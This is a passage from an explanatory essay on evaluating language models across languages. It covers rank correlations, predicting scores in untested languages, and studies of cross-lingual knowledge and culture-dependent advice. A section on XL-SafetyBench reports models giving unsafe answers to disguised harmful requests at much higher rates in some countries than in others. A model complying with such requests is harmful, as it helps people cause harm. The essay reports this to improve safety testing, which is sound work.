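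The higher figure is realistic for some multilingual tests. In INCLUDE-2.0, the median correlation between the ranking in one language and the overall ranking was 0.95. Under the formula's assumptions, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.9 between pairs of languages. The middle row uses a correlation between tasks rather than languages. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category.

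Real tests don't meet the assumptions exactly. Swedish and Danish scores are probably more correlated than Swedish and Burmese scores, so an untested language unlike all the tested ones will be harder to predict than the table suggests. A low correlation can also come from noise, as with INCLUDE-2.0's Oromo questions. The formula would count such a test as very independent, even though the test adds hardly any information about which model is best.

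The correlation also depends on which models the evaluator compares. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Suppose ability common to all languages contributes 90 units of variance to the scores in each language, and ability specific to that language contributes 10. The correlation between languages is then 90/100 = 0.9. If a buyer compares only a few strong models, and the variance from common ability drops to 10 while the language-specific variance stays the same, the correlation falls to 10/20 = 0.5. Testing extra languages is therefore more informative for choosing from a shortlist than for ranking every model on the market.

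Like any measure based on correlations, the formula ignores differences in average score between tests. If every model scores 30 points lower in Luganda, the formula counts Luganda as a repeat of the other tests, even though the drop matters a great deal to a farmer using a model in that language. The effective number of tests helps decide how many languages are needed to rank models, but it should never be a reason to skip testing a language in which people will use a model.

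### Predicting a language from other languages

Leaving out one test at a time also works for languages. Suppose a new model and an older one have both been tested in five languages. An evaluator could predict the new model's score in each omitted language by averaging its scores in the other four, or by taking the older model's score in the omitted language and adding the new model's average lead in the other four.

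| Language | Older model | New model | Predicted from the new model's other scores | Predicted from the older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 80% | 84% | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Spanish | 81% | 86% | 65.3% | 85.3% |
| Hindi | 71% | 74% | 68.3% | 75.8% |
| Swahili | 55% | 62% | 71.3% | 58.8% |
| Yoruba | 38% | 41% | 76.5% | 42.8% |
| Average error | | | 17.9 points | 1.6 points |

The average score across the other languages is a bad prediction because it ignores how hard each language is for models in general. The older model's score reflects that difficulty, so last year's Yoruba results can predict a new model's performance in Yoruba better than this year's results in 40 other languages.

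If no model has any results in Luganda, the evaluator has to use other clues, such as the amount of text in the language and scores in related languages. Luganda and Swahili are both Bantu languages, but Swahili has far more text. Whether such clues work is something to check on languages that do have results, and a few choices make the check more honest:

- Leave out related languages together. Predicting Danish is easy if Swedish and Norwegian are still in the data, but no equally close relative may be available for the language of interest.
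- Leave out the languages with the least data, since untested languages usually have little data too.
- Compare the method with a simple one, such as using the average for languages in the same resource class. In the same spirit, *Gold vs. Translation* credited translated MMLU only with what it added to model size and reading ability.
- Report the largest errors as well as the average. If the predictions for 40 languages are within 5 points in 36 cases and off by 30 points in the other four, an average error of perhaps 5 points gives a poor idea of the risk.

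Even with these precautions, the measured error applies only to languages similar to those in the check. Popular languages are a particularly poor choice for that check, as tests by Ploeger and colleagues on 1,506 languages and by Rajaee and colleagues on 198 suggest. I would use a prediction to decide where to test next, but not to justify skipping a test. A trial with 100 Luganda questions would usually be better evidence than even the most careful prediction.

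### Whether knowledge crosses languages

Predicting a model's performance in one language from its scores in another would be safer if the model could use everything it has learned in all of its languages. For example, it could use a fact from a Japanese article to answer a question in English. Comparing scores alone can't show whether this happens, because a wrong answer may come from weak language skills or from a missing fact.

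Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separate the two by subtracting one gap from another. They tested 79 models on two kinds of multiple-choice question, one that requires knowledge of a local culture and one that doesn't. Each question appeared in English and in one of 13 other languages. The researchers estimated ability with the Rasch model, the formula that HELM's adaptive testing uses, so that questions of different difficulty share one scale. They then calculated:

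GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The general questions show how much worse a model does in the local language than in English. If the gap is smaller on local questions, or the model even does better in the local language, that language presumably makes local facts easier to find.

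| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu and Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The GlobalGap averaged −0.79 over all languages in the main results. At that gap, a model that would get a question right 70% of the time in English would get it right about 51% of the time in the other language. The KnowledgeGap was positive for 98% of model-language pairs. In Telugu and Nepali, the models still did better on local questions in English, because their weak skills in those languages outweighed this advantage. The four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had smaller language handicaps and mostly did better on local questions in the local language.

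A low score in Telugu on questions about Telugu culture doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the facts. Training a model for one language seems to help mainly with the language. In all five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic, the GlobalGap was closer to zero than the average for general models. The KnowledgeGap was larger than that average in the Greek and Polish models but slightly smaller in the Persian and Arabic ones.

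However, translation could inflate the KnowledgeGap. The general questions came from MMLU and were originally in English, while the local questions were written in the local language and translated into English by Claude Sonnet 4. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers scores in the local language on general questions and in English on local questions, and both effects increase the KnowledgeGap. If each translation lowered measured ability by 0.3 units, the KnowledgeGap would be 0.6 even for a model that recalls local facts equally well in both languages. Memorisation could have the same effect, since models are more likely to have been trained on each question in its original language.

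Native speakers removed poor English translations, so translation errors probably don't explain the whole result. A better comparison would use general questions originally written in the local language, such as biology questions from a Greek exam. Both kinds of question would then lose something in translation to English, and the subtraction would largely cancel that loss.

*WikiOriginQA* (Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language of the question fixed and varies the culture the fact comes from. It assigns facts to cultures by comparing when articles on the same subject appeared in 342 language editions of Wikipedia. If the Japanese article on a painter is the oldest, the painter counts as Japanese knowledge. GPT-5 wrote questions from the articles and translated them into English, so a model's weak Japanese should matter less.

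Most models were more accurate on questions from English articles than on those from the other eight languages. Within a language, models did better on topics that also had an English article. This could mean that models rely on English text and transfer knowledge poorly between languages. It could also mean that topics with an English article are more famous, as Haneda and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked some of the questions in the original language, topics with an English article were still easier, which fame could also explain. The comparison is small, with only 10 to 24 such questions in each of the five languages it covers.

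Asking in English also creates a new language problem, because different spellings of Japanese names in Latin letters can look like missing knowledge. The scoring program marked GPT-5 right on 29 of the 108 Japanese questions, or 27%. When the researchers checked the other answers by hand, they found 14 more that were correct, mostly with a different spelling of a Japanese name. Counting these raises the score to 40%.

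Even when a question doesn't require local knowledge, the language it is asked in may change the answer. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no clues about where the user lives, and put them to five small and medium-sized open models in six languages. A model judge scored the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

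To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some answers from each language into the other. The answers originally in English still got better marks. This is good evidence that the Hindi answers had worse content, and that bias alone doesn't explain their lower marks. The evidence comes from only 20 questions, though each model answered every question ten times in each language.

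They also translated the other answers into English and had the judge guess which culture each reflected. It usually picked the culture associated with the original language. Whether this is a fault depends on the user. Somebody who asks in Hindi how to start a business is probably in India and may be glad to get Indian advice, but a Hindi speaker in London would need to check it. An evaluator who tests only in English won't see the advice that either of them will get.

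### Whether safety crosses borders

A model that refuses dangerous requests in one country may not do so in another. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on material from ten countries, with one language per country. One part of the benchmark contains disguised harmful requests that a model should refuse, and the other tests whether the model notices cultural problems in everyday tasks.

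The ten leading international models gave unsafe answers to 34.5% of the harmful requests from the US, on average, compared with 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. Some individual models had much larger differences:

| Model | US | Spain | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.2% | 63.8% |
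| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Grok looked almost as safe as Claude in the American results, but it gave unsafe answers about half the time in Spain. The rank correlation between the American and Spanish results of all ten models is still 0.85, so an evaluator who looked only at the correlation might conclude that the American test was enough.

The countries' requests were not translations of each other. Half of the topics were specific to each country, and even the shared topics had local details, so some countries may have had harder requests. Each country was also tested in only one language, so the results can't show whether the language or the local content caused the differences. These limits make Grok's result harder to explain, but they don't make Grok safer to use in Spain.

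Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models that developers had built or adapted for particular countries. Some of them rarely gave unsafe answers, but often because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent. A low rate of unsafe answers can therefore mean two very different things, since:

unsafe answers + proper refusals + irrelevant replies = 100%

Of seven local models with an unsafe rate below 35%, four gave more irrelevant replies than proper refusals. CroissantLLM, a French-English model, had an unsafe rate of only 8.0% but scored close to chance on Global MMLU. The researchers also excluded 22% of its responses because of technical problems.

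Such a model isn't dangerous in its present form, but if its developer improves its French without training it to refuse, it may start giving useful answers to harmful requests. Publishing the three shares separately would make this risk visible. The international models hardly ever gave irrelevant replies, so their unsafe rates are easier to interpret.

How reliably a model refuses harmful requests is also a poor guide to its cultural sensitivity. Across the ten international models, those with fewer unsafe answers tended to notice more cultural problems, with a correlation of −0.74 between the two rates, but among the seven whose weights are not public, the correlation was only −0.27, which could easily be chance. Most of the local models noticed fewer than 15% of the cultural problems, so building a model for a country doesn't guarantee that it knows the country's customs.

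### From tests to real use

In real use, nobody tells the model which ability it needs. For example, throwing away bread is disrespectful in Türkiye. A model may have learned this and mention it when somebody briefly describes a plan to throw some away. Recognizing that the custom is relevant is harder when the bread is a minor detail in a long request for help with something else.

Choi and colleagues tested the same customs in both situations. The ten international models recognised the problem in 83.2% of 200 short requests but in only 49.9% of 1,000 longer tasks that contained it as a detail, and every model did worse on the longer tasks. The drop may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks in which the problem was easy to overlook. Even so, a test made up of direct questions about customs would considerably overestimate how often a model warns its users.

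More direct questions, even covering more countries, would not have revealed this. An evaluator can get closer to real use by hiding a known difficulty in a realistic task, as Choi and colleagues did, or by starting with questions from real conversations, as Jain and Chopra did. Both are still designed tests with one request and one reply.

The agricultural service in Uganda would therefore need a trial with farmers. It could have 200 of them ask the model their own questions, by voice if the service will use voice, and have a Luganda-speaking agricultural adviser check each answer before the farmer acts on it. The service should count farmers who give up as failures, since leaving them out would make the model look better than it is. It should also record which questions the published benchmarks would have covered. If the model does well on those and badly on the rest, the benchmarks are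 a poor guide to this use, however many languages they include.

A trial of this size can find common problems but not rare ones. If none of the 200 answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With 10,000 questions a month, that would be up to 150 dangerous answers. The service would have to keep checking a sample of answers after the launch, and have an adviser handle questions about pesticides or animal medicines until it had checked several thousand.
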